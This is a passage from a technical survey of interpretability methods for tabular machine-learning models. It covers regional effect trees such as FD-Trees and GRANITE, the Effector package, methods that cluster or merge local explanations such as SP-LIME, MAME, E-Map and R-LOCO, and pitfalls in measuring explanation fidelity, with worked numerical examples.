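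On one dataset, the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and every FD-Tree for a random forest split first on whether the person was married. Being young lowered the prediction for both groups, but more for married people. Being old lowered it for married people and raised it for unmarried people. A single curve for age would average these opposite effects.

### Regional disagreement in GRANITE

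Herbinger and colleagues presented GRANITE in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. It generalises the earlier methods by letting the user choose which two explanations should agree. Let φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) be the effects or scores that two methods give feature i, both computed only on the cases in a region Ω. The regional disagreement is

R(Ω) = E[ Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i)) ],

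where ℓ is a loss such as the square, and the average runs over the cases in Ω if the explanations are local. GRANITE looks for regions Ω₁, …, Ω_K that do not overlap, cover the whole input space and minimise R(Ω₁) + … + R(Ω_K).

As printed, both this objective and the one for FD-Trees add the regions' averages without weighting them by size. A region of twenty unusual cases can then count as much as one of a thousand ordinary cases, and a split that leaves the average the same in both halves doubles the total. Weighting each region by its share of the cases avoids both problems. GADGET's Rⱼ already weights regions by size because it sums over cases instead of averaging.

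The two explanations must describe the same behaviour, such as the prediction for one case or the expected loss. They can then differ only in how they assign credit for interactions or mask features. Herbinger and colleagues prove a theorem about each of these differences.

If only the treatment of interactions differs, then

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ w_S Δ(S), summed over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature.

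Here Δ(S) is the part of the score that belongs to the interaction among exactly the features in S. Every interaction has weight 1 in a full effect, 1/|S| in a Shapley value, and 0 in a pure effect, and w_S is the difference between the two methods' weights. For X₁ in the running example, the full effect exceeds the pure effect by 3x₁x₂, and the Shapley value exceeds the pure effect by half that amount. The three methods differ only in how they weight interactions, so they agree in regions without interactions.

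A second result connects local effects with global importance. If the features are independent and ℓ is the square, the average disagreement between full and pure effects equals

Σᵢ (total Sobol index of i − first-order Sobol index of i).

In the running example, the total indices add up to 23 and the first-order indices to 5. The difference of 18 is the sum of the gaps for X₁ and X₂. In each half after the split on X₂, both indices of X₁ are 9, so the two rankings of importance also agree.

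The theorem about masking compares conditional with marginal explanations. Let w be the probability density of the masked features given the values of the features in S, divided by their density regardless of those values. The difference between the two explanations of a prediction is then what the explanation method would give for the function

δ(x, S) = E[(w − 1) · f(x_S, X₋S)],

where the average draws the masked features X₋S regardless of x_S. If the features in a region are independent, w is 1 everywhere and δ is zero. Regions with less dependence therefore bring conditional and marginal explanations closer together.

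However, explanations that agree can still be wrong. ICE curves and PDPs both use marginal masking, so they can agree perfectly while relying on the same unrealistic cases. Laberge and colleagues also mention research that uses disagreement as a warning sign of irregularities in a model or its data, and searching for agreement could hide such signs.

### Splits that reduce dependence

Before GRANITE, transformation trees were the main method for splitting data to account for dependence between features. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues describe these trees as dividing the cases until the distribution of one chosen feature no longer depends on the others. Marginal and conditional permutation importance then coincide. If the feature is completely independent of the others in every leaf, its PDP also coincides with its conditional curve.

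Suppose again that X₄ is X₃ plus standard normal noise. Over the whole input space, the marginal curve of X₄ is 2x₄ and the conditional curve is 2x₄ + tanh(x₄). A transformation tree for X₄ splits on X₃, after which both curves are 2x₄ + 1 where X₃ = 1 and 2x₄ − 1 where X₃ = −1. Splitting on X₂ as well gives four regions in which all the methods agree about all the features.

Unlike the split on X₂, the split on X₃ does not mark a change in the model's logic, because the slope of X₄ is 2 on both sides. Transformation trees use only the distribution of the features, so they would return the same regions for any model of the same data. A PDP is safer to read within their leaves, but the leaves are not evidence that the model treats two groups differently. GRANITE can produce either kind of split, so anyone reading one of its trees needs to know which disagreement it minimised.

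### Bicycle rentals by working day

The standard test for these methods is a dataset of hourly rentals in 2011 and 2012 from Capital Bikeshare, an American bicycle-sharing system. A model predicts the number of rentals from the hour, the date and the weather. Laberge and colleagues found that every FD-Tree they trained on this dataset split first on whether the day was a working day, although the later splits varied.

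The main model for GRANITE used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Its typical error was 43 rentals, against a standard deviation of 181 in the data. When GRANITE minimised the gap between ICE curves and PDPs, it returned three regions defined by working day and hour. Predictions peak at the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early morning of a working day, the curves of all ten features are flat, so no feature, including the weather, changes the predictions much. The global curves don't show this because they combine those hours with feature values from the rest of the day.

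The importance of the other features also changes from region to region. Temperature matters more than the year on non-working days after the early morning, but less on working days. "Working day" contributes only through interactions, which explains why its rank differed so much across the random forest's three importance rankings.

To measure the effect of depth, Herbinger and colleagues found the regions using training data and calculated the disagreement on test data, averaging over five runs. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained for gradient boosting.

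| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and PDPs | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and the pure effect on the loss | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional curves and PDPs | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The results for a neural network and a random forest were similar, with 3 and 4 per cent of the disagreement between ICE curves and PDPs left at depth 3. A single split removed about 70 per cent of it in all three models. These figures come from data that the search had not seen, so the regions reflect more than chance patterns in the training sample. But the table has no row for random trees, which Laberge and colleagues found also reduce disagreement, so it overstates how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right conditions.

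A tree of depth 3 can have eight leaves, so ten features can produce up to 80 curves instead of ten. Laberge and colleagues accept this extra reading in order to get a faithful account.

### Memory, smooth effects and other limits

FD-Trees and GRANITE are fast because they compute all the model outputs they need before the search begins. For each feature, they fill a table with N rows and N columns, where N is the number of cases. The entry in row n and column m is the model's output for case m when its value of the feature is replaced with that of case n. The average of a row is a point on the PDP, and the average of a column is the mean of one ICE curve. To evaluate a candidate region, the algorithm only has to average over the rows and columns of the cases inside it.

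These tables grow with the square of the sample size. For the bicycle data, 1,000 hours and ten features require 10 million numbers. All 17,379 hours would require about 3 billion, or 24 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Laberge and colleagues therefore used 600 cases, and Herbinger and colleagues usually used 1,000 to 2,000. Filling the tables for 1,000 cases and 30 features took at most ten seconds in the GRANITE tests, but a slow model would take much longer because the model has to run once for every entry. Small samples also represent rare groups poorly. If 1 per cent of patients have a certain illness, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, too few to form their own leaf under GRANITE's default minimum of 20.

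Trees suit effects that change abruptly, as the effect of the hour does between working days and weekends. They are less suited to effects that change smoothly. Suppose that X₂ in the running example can take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The slope of X₁ is then 3x₂, which changes smoothly with x₂. Dividing the range of X₂ into K equal parts leaves 1/K² of the original gap, so four regions leave about 6 per cent and ten leave 1 per cent. Nothing in the model changes abruptly at the borders between these regions. A reader who sees slopes of −2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25 might think that the model has a separate rule for each of four groups, when it has a single continuous rule.

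GRANITE can avoid some of these splits by removing only interactions among three or more features. A two-feature plot can then show each remaining pairwise interaction. For the bicycle data, this version splits only on working day and shows the joint effect of hour and temperature in each subset. Warm weather raises the predictions most in the afternoon on non-working days and at commuting times on working days. Herbinger and colleagues do not yet have a principled way to decide which groups of features to treat together.

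The greedy search can also miss an interaction. One example is f = X₁X₂X₃, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. If X₁ is the only feature of interest, as in REPID, a split on X₂ does not help, because the slope of X₁ is still 1 for half of the cases on each side and −1 for the other half. An algorithm that requires every split to improve the result stops there, even though also splitting on X₃ would remove all the variation. If all three features are of interest, the first split removes a third of the total gap and the search can continue.

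When a tree splits the data on the same feature that a curve plots, the curve breaks at the split point. In the bicycle data, the curve for the hour can jump between 6 and 7 a.m. only because the averages on the two sides come from different cases. Laberge and colleagues warn that this jump does not mean that the model's output jumps.

Whether a feature's effect changes across the data also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a depression model adds 1 to the log-odds of depression for every patient with insomnia. There is no interaction on that scale, and so no reason to split. But insomnia raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent and a probability of 5 per cent only to 12.5 per cent, so an algorithm that works with probabilities may separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Both descriptions are accurate, but the doctor has to know which scale the curves use before concluding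 that the model follows different logic for the two groups.

### The Effector package in 2026

Software for regional effects has been scattered. Gkolemis and colleagues compared the available libraries in July 2026 and reported that REPID and GADGET exist only as reference code in R, and that the code for FD-Trees covers PDPs and Shapley values but not ALE. Their Python package, Effector, offers global and regional versions of five kinds of effect curve: PDPs, a slope-based version of PDPs, two forms of ALE, and Shapley effects. It works with any model of tabular data that a user can call as a function.

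In the 2026 version, a single command ranks the features, searches for subspaces, chooses which splits to keep and writes the result to a web page. A chart shows each feature's importance and heterogeneity, both in the units of the output, such as rentals per hour. Important features are worth splitting if their effects vary; otherwise one curve is enough.

Effector keeps a split only if it improves the explanation as a whole. It adds up the curves to predict the model's output and calculates how much of the output's variance they reproduce. For the neural network trained on the bicycle data, the global curves reproduced 70.3 per cent. Splitting the curve for the hour by working day, and then by temperature or year, added 18.7 percentage points. Splitting the temperature curve added another 1.1 points, bringing the total to 90.2 per cent. Splits for humidity and wind speed added less than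 the one-point minimum.

Effector also rejected splits for "working day" and year. On their own, they would have added 5.5 and 2.6 points, but they described interactions that the split for the hour had already captured. Adding them would have counted the same interaction twice and made the explanation less accurate. This check addresses a weakness of trees that aim only to reduce variation, which can choose a split that makes one feature's curves more uniform but adds no new information about the model.

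The package is also fast. With 10,000 cases and five features, it computed the effects in at most 0.27 seconds for every method except Shapley effects, which took 10 to 100 times as long. The search for subspaces then took one or two milliseconds because it did not have to run the model again.

However, Effector builds a separate tree for each feature, as REPID does. In the bicycle example, the subspaces for the hour depend on working day, temperature and year, while those for temperature depend on hour, humidity and year. Separate trees are well suited to studying how the hour affects predicted rentals. For a full comparison of working days with other days, a single tree from GADGET, FD-Trees or GRANITE would be better, because with Effector the reader would have to combine curves that divide the data in different ways.

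## Grouping cases by their individual explanations

Some methods start with single cases, explaining each prediction separately with a local method such as LIME. They then select, merge or cluster the explanations until there are few enough for a person to read. Partitioning algorithms instead start with the whole dataset and divide it.

### Picking representative cases

The developers of LIME proposed the simplest version, called submodular pick or SP-LIME. It shows the user a small number of cases, each with its LIME explanation. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i, the importance of feature j is

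Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).

The score of a set of cases is the total importance Iⱼ of the features used in at least one of their explanations. The algorithm keeps adding the case that raises this score most, until it reaches the number of cases the user is willing to read. Suppose insomnia has an importance of 3, an earlier episode 2 and exercise 1. A patient whose explanation uses insomnia and an earlier episode scores 5, so the algorithm picks that patient first. Another patient whose explanation uses only those two features would add nothing, so the next pick is someone whose explanation uses exercise. The score is submodular and adding a case never lowers it, so this greedy search reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score.

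The score depends on which features an explanation uses but not on the direction of their effects. In f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, the effect of X₁ reverses between the two halves of the data. One case's explanation can use all four features. Adding a case from the other half then doesn't raise the score, so the user may never see the reversal.

The user also doesn't learn which other cases each explanation applies to. In *Equi-explanation Maps*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) tested how well the nearest representative's explanation predicted the black box's label for new points. With four representatives, SP-LIME's predictions matched the black box on 49 per cent of points for heart disease and 56 per cent for diabetes, about as good as tossing a coin. They sampled the points uniformly from the features' ranges, so many may not resemble real patients.

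### Merging local rules

If the local explanations are if-then rules, an algorithm can merge them into a global rule set. Chowdhury and colleagues briefly describe GLocalX, which merges the rules hierarchically into a set intended to reproduce the black-box model's behaviour.

Merging local rules is difficult because each rule is reliable only near the case it came from, but its conditions don't include that limit. One patient's rule might be "if the patient has insomnia and does not exercise, predict depression", and another's "if the patient has insomnia and has had an earlier episode, predict depression". Shortening both to "if the patient has insomnia, predict depression" would also cover patients who exercise and have had no earlier episode, whom the network may label healthy. Even without merging, a patient can meet the conditions of two local rules that predict different labels.

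Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, measure and reduce such contradictions. Let Cᵢ and Cⱼ be the cases that two rules cover, and N the nearest neighbours of case i. The rules contradict each other if they predict different labels and their overlap

|Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ ∩ N| / |(Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ) ∩ N|

reaches a threshold, which the experiments set at 1 per cent. Each rule's contradiction score averages these overlaps across its neighbours' rules, with more weight on pairs that use the same features.

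To resolve a contradiction between two rules, the method finds the single condition that best separates the conflicting predictions among the cases both rules cover. It adds this condition to the rule that is too general, provided the rule still covers the case it was meant to explain. On six standard datasets, this lowered the average contradiction score by 5.7 to 13.5 per cent, with a mean of 10.6 per cent, so most of the contradiction remained. The rules' F1 score hardly changed. Bobek and Mozolewski call this score fidelity, but they calculated it against the true labels, so it does not measure whether the rules still match the black box.

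They also state that narrowing a rule can never raise its contradiction score. Narrowing can't raise the number of shared cases, but it can raise the overlap. Suppose one rule covers ten neighbours and a conflicting rule covers four of the same ten, an overlap of 0.4. If a new condition removes one shared case and five others from the first rule, the rules share three of the five cases they now cover between them, and the overlap rises to 0.6.

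The largest improvement was for a random forest that uses sensor readings to recognise what a coal-cutting machine is doing. Bobek and Mozolewski added experts' rules to the local ones and allowed the algorithm to narrow only the local rules. The contradiction score fell by 69 per cent and F1 rose by 15 per cent. However, if the forest departs from the experts' rules, a local rule that contradicts them may be correct about the forest. Narrowing that rule makes the explanation more agreeable to experts but hides a difference they might want to know about.

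The method also leaves one rule per case. It makes the collection more consistent, but someone still has to merge or select rules to get a readable global explanation.

### From single cases to the whole dataset

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build a tree called MAME, with single cases as its leaves and the whole dataset as its root. Each case i has a vector of weights θᵢ, which is its linear explanation. The method chooses all these vectors together to minimise

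Σᵢ [Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) (f(z) − zᵀθᵢ)² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁] + β Σ wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂.

The first term is LIME's error on artificial cases z near xᵢ, where ψ gives closer cases more weight. The second keeps each explanation short by pushing small weights to zero. The last term, summed over pairs of cases, penalises differences between their explanations, and wᵢⱼ sets how strongly the method pulls the explanations of cases i and j together.

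At β = 0, every case keeps its own LIME explanation. As β rises, explanations move closer together, and cases whose explanations become identical form a group. Groups merge until one explanation covers every case, and these merges form a tree. After building the tree, the method fits a new explanation to the black box's outputs for each group. A doctor could start at the root, look at a few large groups, and follow one branch down to a single patient.

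The choice of wᵢⱼ strongly influences the groups. In the tests on public data, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the cases by the black box's output and linked only adjacent cases. Cases can merge only along these links, so every group is an unbroken stretch of the sorted list. For example, a group may contain all patients with a predicted risk between 20 and 35 per cent, whatever the reasons for their risk. Two patients with the same reasons but very different predicted risks can share a group only if it also includes everyone between them.

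The tests compared MAME with SP-LIME and with a two-step method that fits LIME explanations first and then clusters them. They measured how well each explanation predicted the change in output between a baseline and a test case. Averaged over five datasets, MAME's error was 34 per cent lower than SP-LIME's for neural networks and 11 per cent lower for random forests. It was only 8 and 2 per cent lower than the two-step method's, so most of the gain came from grouping the explanations and little from fitting and grouping them at the same time.

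In a test with thirty data scientists, ten per method, MAME's groups were much easier to use. Each participant saw four groups with their explanations, assigned ten loan applications to them, and guessed the probability of repayment that a random forest had predicted for each application. On average, participants chose the right group for 7.5 of the ten applications with MAME, 2.9 with SP-LIME and 0.7 with the two-step method. Guessing at random would give 2.5. The typical error in the guessed probability was about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with either of the others.

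The expert study used sensor data from 2,500 oil wells and a neural network that predicts a type of pump failure. MAME first built a tree without expert input, and one level of it had four groups. Experts noticed that two of these groups contained the same type of pump from different groups of manufacturers, and they knew that these pumps behaved differently. In another test, an expert specified four groups of similar manufacturers in advance, and the researchers built this information into wᵢⱼ. MAME then reproduced the expert's four groups exactly, while the two-step method mixed them.

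The first result is better evidence because the method found a meaningful difference that no one had specified in advance. The second shows that MAME can follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether the network itself treats those manufacturers differently.

### Clustering the explanations

An analyst can also treat each local explanation as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the points. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) presents an interactive tool for this. The tool compresses the explanations with principal component analysis, then groups them with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. One panel shows the explanations as dots on a map, and another shows each group's average score for every feature. Users can split or merge groups by hand.

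An expert tried the tool on a neural network that approves or rejects credit applications, using data on 6,600 applicants. One group had no feature with a high score, so he removed it as noise. The rest formed five groups, in which different features dominated, such as recent credit inquiries, the age of the applicant's accounts or a record of late payment. These groups are close to a differential explanation, but removing the unexplained applicants makes the explanation look more complete than it is. When the expert replaced the most important features with random numbers and retrained the network, about two-thirds of applicants fell into a group with no clear reason for the network's decisions.

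Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists. Several asked what the positions on the map meant and where its axes were. The map has no axes that correspond to features, because it only places similar explanations near each other.

A lack of axes points to the main cost of clustering explanations. Cases with similar explanations need not be similar themselves, so a group may have no short description. Take f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄ again, with independent features, and compare two cases:

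- case A has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1
- case B has X₁ = −1 and X₂ = −1

If A and B have the same X₃ and X₄, their Shapley values are identical, because X₁ and X₂ each receive 1.5x₁x₂, which is 1.5 for both cases. An algorithm that clusters these values cannot separate A from B, although raising X₁ raises the output for A and lowers it for B. It may also separate A from a case with X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 1, even though X₁ has the same effect in both. The groups reflect the sizes of the contributions instead of the model's logic. Clustering the cases by their slopes would separate A from B.

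### Groups made of boxes

Equi-explanation maps avoid groups without borders by building every group from boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper limit on every feature. Chowdhury and colleagues' algorithm, E-Map, works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains the full range of every feature.
2. At each corner, find the nearest point where the black box's label changes, and fit a linear explanation there.
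3. If the corners' explanations differ by more than a tolerance ε, cut the box in half along the feature whose two sides have the most different explanations. Repeat this for each half.
4. Merge boxes with similar explanations into regions, and give each region the average explanation of its boxes, weighted by volume.

For a model of heart disease with three features, the result was four regions. In one of them, people are aged 29 to 44 with a cholesterol level of 285 to 364, and cholesterol has 68 per cent of the weight. Another region gives 54 per cent of the weight to the result of an electrocardiogram, but it consists of three separate boxes:

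| Age | Cholesterol | Electrocardiogram category |
|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 126–285 | 0 |
| 29–44 | 364–564 | 1–2 |
| 63–77 | 284–364 | 2 |

Each box is easy to read, but it would be hard to describe the people in it in one sentence. The printed boxes also leave gaps. For example, a 50-year-old with a cholesterol level of 400 belongs to none of the four regions.

With four regions, E-Map matched the black box on 86 per cent of points for heart disease and 88 per cent for diabetes, far more than SP-LIME, but it took about five times as many numbers to present. Ten students compared the map with rules from MUSE. They predicted labels 8.5 per cent better with MUSE, but were 46 per cent more accurate with the map at naming the main features in a region. The comparison on features favoured the map because the researchers took the correct answers from LIME, whose output E-Map is designed to approximate.

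The algorithm checks only the corners of each box, so it can miss a change in the model's logic in the middle. A box has 2ᵈ corners for d features, which is over a million for 20 features. Many of these corners are combinations of extreme values that no patient has.

### Credit from a branch the model did not use

Amoukou and Brunel raise another objection to clustering Shapley values, which is that a variable can receive credit in a subspace where it doesn't affect the output. In their two-branch example, the output is a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when X₆ is at most 0 and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ otherwise, yet X₃ receives credit in both branches.

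This leak is easy to calculate if all four coefficients are 1 and the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders of learning the features. In half of these orders X₃ comes before X₆, so the branch is still unknown and X₃ has an even chance of mattering. It contributes x₃/2 in those orders and nothing in the rest, which gives it a Shapley value of x₃/4. X₁ contributes x₁ when it comes after X₆ and x₁/2 when it comes before, so its Shapley value is 3x₁/4.

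The table applies this to one case, for which the model's output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

| Feature | Value | Shapley value against all cases | Shapley value against cases with X₆ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| X₂ | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| X₃ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| X₆ | −0.5 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

X₃ scores higher than X₁ when the comparison is against all cases, so someone who wants to know which features the model used for this case would get the wrong answer.

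One defence of Shapley values is that they explain something different: why the output is 0.3 when the average is 0, which includes the choice of branch. High values of X₃ and X₄ would have led to an output of 1.2 if X₆ had been positive. In the table, these two features get 0.3 in total for making a high output more likely, and the score of X₆ includes a matching −0.3 for selecting the other branch. This explanation is complete, but a reader has to know that the 0.3 and the −0.3 belong together.

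The reply is sound. Shapley values also give no credit to an independent feature that the model never uses, so the leak affects only features used in at least one branch. But the doctor asked about the network's logic for a particular group, and scores against the whole population do not answer that. The last column of the table shows that the analyst can keep Shapley values and remove the leak by comparing the case only with others in its own subspace. GADGET does this when it recalculates the values after each split. Someone must still find the subspace first.

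Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, take a similar view of the dispute. They argue that "importance" has no single meaning, that different measures estimate different quantities, and that analysts will probably need several. Their own measure, cohort Shapley, uses groups of real cases to explain one prediction. For a set S of features, the cohort contains everyone who resembles the target case on all features in S, and the value of S is

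ν(S) = (average output in the cohort) − (average output overall).

Shapley's formula then divides the total among the features. The method never creates an impossible case, such as a patient whose average blood oxygen is below the minimum. It can also credit a feature that the model does not use, if that feature is related to ones the model does use. Mase and colleagues consider this useful for finding indirect discrimination, for instance when a lender's model has no data on race but uses features that depend on race.

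Cohort Shapley does not remove the leak, however. Before X₆ enters the set S, the cohort contains cases from both branches, so X₃ still receives credit.

Replacing ν(S) with ν(S)² gives local Shapley values whose average over all cases is exactly the Shapley division of the output's variance, whereas ordinary local values can cancel out when averaged. An analyst could therefore add up these new values within each subspace to see how much of a feature's global importance comes from there.

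### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, clusters a different kind of score. LOCO stands for "leave out covariates", and a covariate is another word for a feature. To score feature j, an analyst trains one model f₀ on all features and another model f₋ⱼ without feature j. For a numerical outcome y with variance σ², the score for one case is

Δⱼ = [(y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f₀(x))²] / σ²,

which is the increase in squared error from leaving the feature out. Global LOCO averages this over all cases. R-LOCO averages within groups:

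1. Calculate the scores Δ₁, …, Δ_d for every case.
2. Cluster the cases by these scores. The default algorithm, Affinity Propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Average the scores in each cluster and use the result as the explanation for all its members.
4. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

In the two-branch example, leaving out X₁ increases the loss by x₁² when X₆ is negative and has no effect when X₆ is positive. Without dividing by σ², the average scores for X₁ to X₄ are ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 in the negative branch and 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓ in the positive branch, while X₆ scores ⅓ in both. Clustering can therefore separate the branches by the features they use. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one branch, the scores of features such as X₁ and X₃ depend only on that branch. If some members come from another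 branch, the error in these scores grows in proportion to their share. The score of X₆ still depends on both branches, which it must do to measure the effect of choosing between them.

R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so an analyst without access to the black box can use it. But it then describes newly trained models instead of the black box itself. If feature j has a near-copy in the data, f₋ⱼ can use that copy, so j may score close to zero even if the black box relies on it heavily. Conditional importance scores shrink for the same reason.

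Assigning new cases is a weak point because the clusters are based on the scores, but new cases are assigned using the original features. Suppose a network relies on sleep for patients who either both smoke and exercise or do neither, and on age for everyone else. If half of the patients smoke, half exercise, and all features are independent, then half of the patients in each cluster smoke and half exercise. Every new patient is then equally far from both clusters on average under Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences in each feature. The printed rule also compares total distances instead of averages. A new case would therefore be assigned to a cluster of ten cases at an average distance of 5 (a total of 50) over a cluster of a hundred cases at an average distance of 1 (a total of 100).

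### How well R-LOCO finds the active features

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial functions whose active features they knew. The first is the two-branch example with all coefficients equal to 1. The second adds squares and square roots, and the third consists of products of features, with two separate switches. The researchers left the switches, such as X₆, out of the scoring. For a case with k active features, they counted how many of those features were among the method's top k. The table gives this count as a share of k, averaged over 50 runs.

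| Method | Two branches | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the original features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO performs much better than the other methods, and the first row shows that most of its remaining errors come from clustering. On the hardest function, clustering by scores was barely better than clustering by the original features.

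The 41 per cent for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the values themselves. In the two-branch example, active features receive three-quarters of their value and inactive ones a quarter. With X₆ left out, ranking the other features by the size of their scores should find the active ones about 80 per cent of the time. The paper reports using exact Shapley values but does not include this calculation. R-LOCO's 97 per cent would still be better, but by much less than in the table.

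The test also suits R-LOCO because the test treats X₁ as important whenever its branch is active, even if x₁ is almost zero and contributes almost nothing to the prediction. An average over a cluster identifies the features that a branch uses, whereas a Shapley value depends on the individual case. For a differential explanation, the cluster average is closer to what the doctor asked for.

On two real datasets, the researchers set each method's most important features to zero and measured how much the error of an XGBoost model rose. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO's features raised the error most, and clustering Shapley values was no better than using them individually. On Californian house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, while FD-Trees were slightly better beyond that. These tests measure importance by prediction error, as R-LOCO does, and a value of zero can be unrealistic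 for many features.

R-LOCO has a more basic limitation, which Amoukou and Brunel illustrate with the function X₂ · sgn(X₁), where sgn is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. The effect of X₂ reverses with the sign of X₁, but squared errors have no sign, so both features score x₂² on both sides. They suggest adding the signed difference f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) to the scores and say that this separates the two sides, but it does not if X₂ is symmetric around zero. For example, a case with X₁ positive and X₂ = 0.5 and a case with X₁ negative and X₂ = −0.5 both have an output of 0.5 and the same scores, including the signed ones.

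The same happens with 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where the scores of X₁ and X₂ are both proportional to x₁² whether X₂ is −1 or 1. R-LOCO can find subspaces in which the model uses different features, but it can miss subspaces in which the same feature has opposite effects. GADGET separates these because it compares whole effect curves, which, unlike a single score, show the direction of the effect.

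## Measuring fidelity overall and in each subspace

Anyone who can run the black box can check an explanation of it by running both on the same cases and comparing their outputs. The fidelity score depends on the measure and the choice of cases.

### What the measures compare

For a black box f that outputs labels, fidelity is usually the agreement rate between f and the explanation T. For numeric outputs, the usual measure is explained variance,

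R² = 1 − Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − T(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²,

where f̄ is the average output. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation that always gives the average. Effector reports this figure, but Gkolemis and colleagues found it in none of the nine other libraries they checked in July 2026.

Some papers report fidelity as an error, so lower values are better. One example is *ExplainReduce* (2025), a method that condenses many local explanations into a few. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) calculates the typical error on 50,000 artificial cases, so its figure doesn't measure agreement on real inputs.

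All these measures compare the explanation with the black box's output, not with the true label. Fidelity can therefore differ considerably from accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that some surrogates closely matched a neural network but predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) scores explanations of hate-speech classifiers by how well they match the reasons people gave. This agreement is different from fidelity, because an explanation could score well by highlighting sensible words that didn't affect the classifier's prediction.

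Coverage and overlap need no labels, because they depend only on which rules apply to which cases, but they affect how to read a fidelity figure. Suppose the rules cover 70 per cent of patients and agree with the network on 99 per cent of those, while the default label agrees on 60 per cent of the rest. Overall fidelity is then 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 60 = 87.3 per cent, but a paper could report 99 per cent by counting only the covered cases. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead uses "coverage" for the share of test cases on which a local surrogate fits acceptably well, and advises analysts to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

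### The score of a constant answer

If the network labels 95 per cent of patients healthy, the explanation "everyone is healthy" has a fidelity of 95 per cent. It also has full coverage, no overlap and the minimum possible length.

This can happen with real models. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, retrained a network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, so that it would predict a pass about equally often across racial groups. The difference between groups fell to about one percentage point only when the network predicted a pass for over 99 per cent of students. The explanation "everyone passes" would have a fidelity of over 99 per cent for that network.

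The simplest remedy is to report the constant's score next to the explanation's. If m is the share of the most common label, then

(fidelity − m) / (1 − m)

is the proportion of the constant's errors that the explanation removes. With m at 95 per cent, a fidelity of 96 per cent removes only a fifth of them. Explained variance has this comparison built in, since a constant scores at most 0.

Fidelity can also be measured by AUROC, the probability that the explanation scores a random case the black box labels positive above a random case it labels negative. An explanation that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. Balagopalan and colleagues tested models that predict death in intensive care and labelled only about 3 per cent of patients positive. Agreement rates for men and women differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but AUROC differed by up to 6.6 points.

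### A good average and a bad subspace

Suppose an explanation agrees with the network on 98 per cent of cases in nine tenths of the data and on 60 per cent in the remaining tenth. Its overall fidelity is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 per cent.

A doctor who works mainly with the remaining tenth would be relying on an explanation that is wrong for two patients in five.

The overall figure does set a limit on how bad a subspace can be. If overall fidelity is F and the subspace contains a share p of the cases, the worst possibility is that all the disagreements fall inside it. Its fidelity is therefore at least

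1 − (1 − F)/p.

For F = 94.2 per cent and p = 10 per cent, this limit is 42 per cent. For any subspace with less than 5.8 per cent of the cases, it is zero, so fidelity there could be zero despite the high average.

Explained variance can be even more misleading. Suppose a model's predictions of days in hospital average 2 for younger patients and 12 for older ones, with a standard deviation of 1 day in each group, and the groups are equally large. A surrogate that uses only the patient's group predicts 2 or 12. The total variance is 25 between the groups plus 1 within them, so the surrogate explains 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the variance overall but none of the variance within either group.

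### How many cases a subspace needs

Calculating fidelity separately for each subspace leaves fewer cases for each figure. On n randomly chosen cases, a fidelity of F has a standard error of about √(F(1 − F)/n). Suppose an explanation scores 85 per cent on 100 smokers and 92 per cent on 100 non-smokers. The standard errors are 3.6 and 2.7 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is

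√(3.6² + 2.7²) ≈ 4.5 points.

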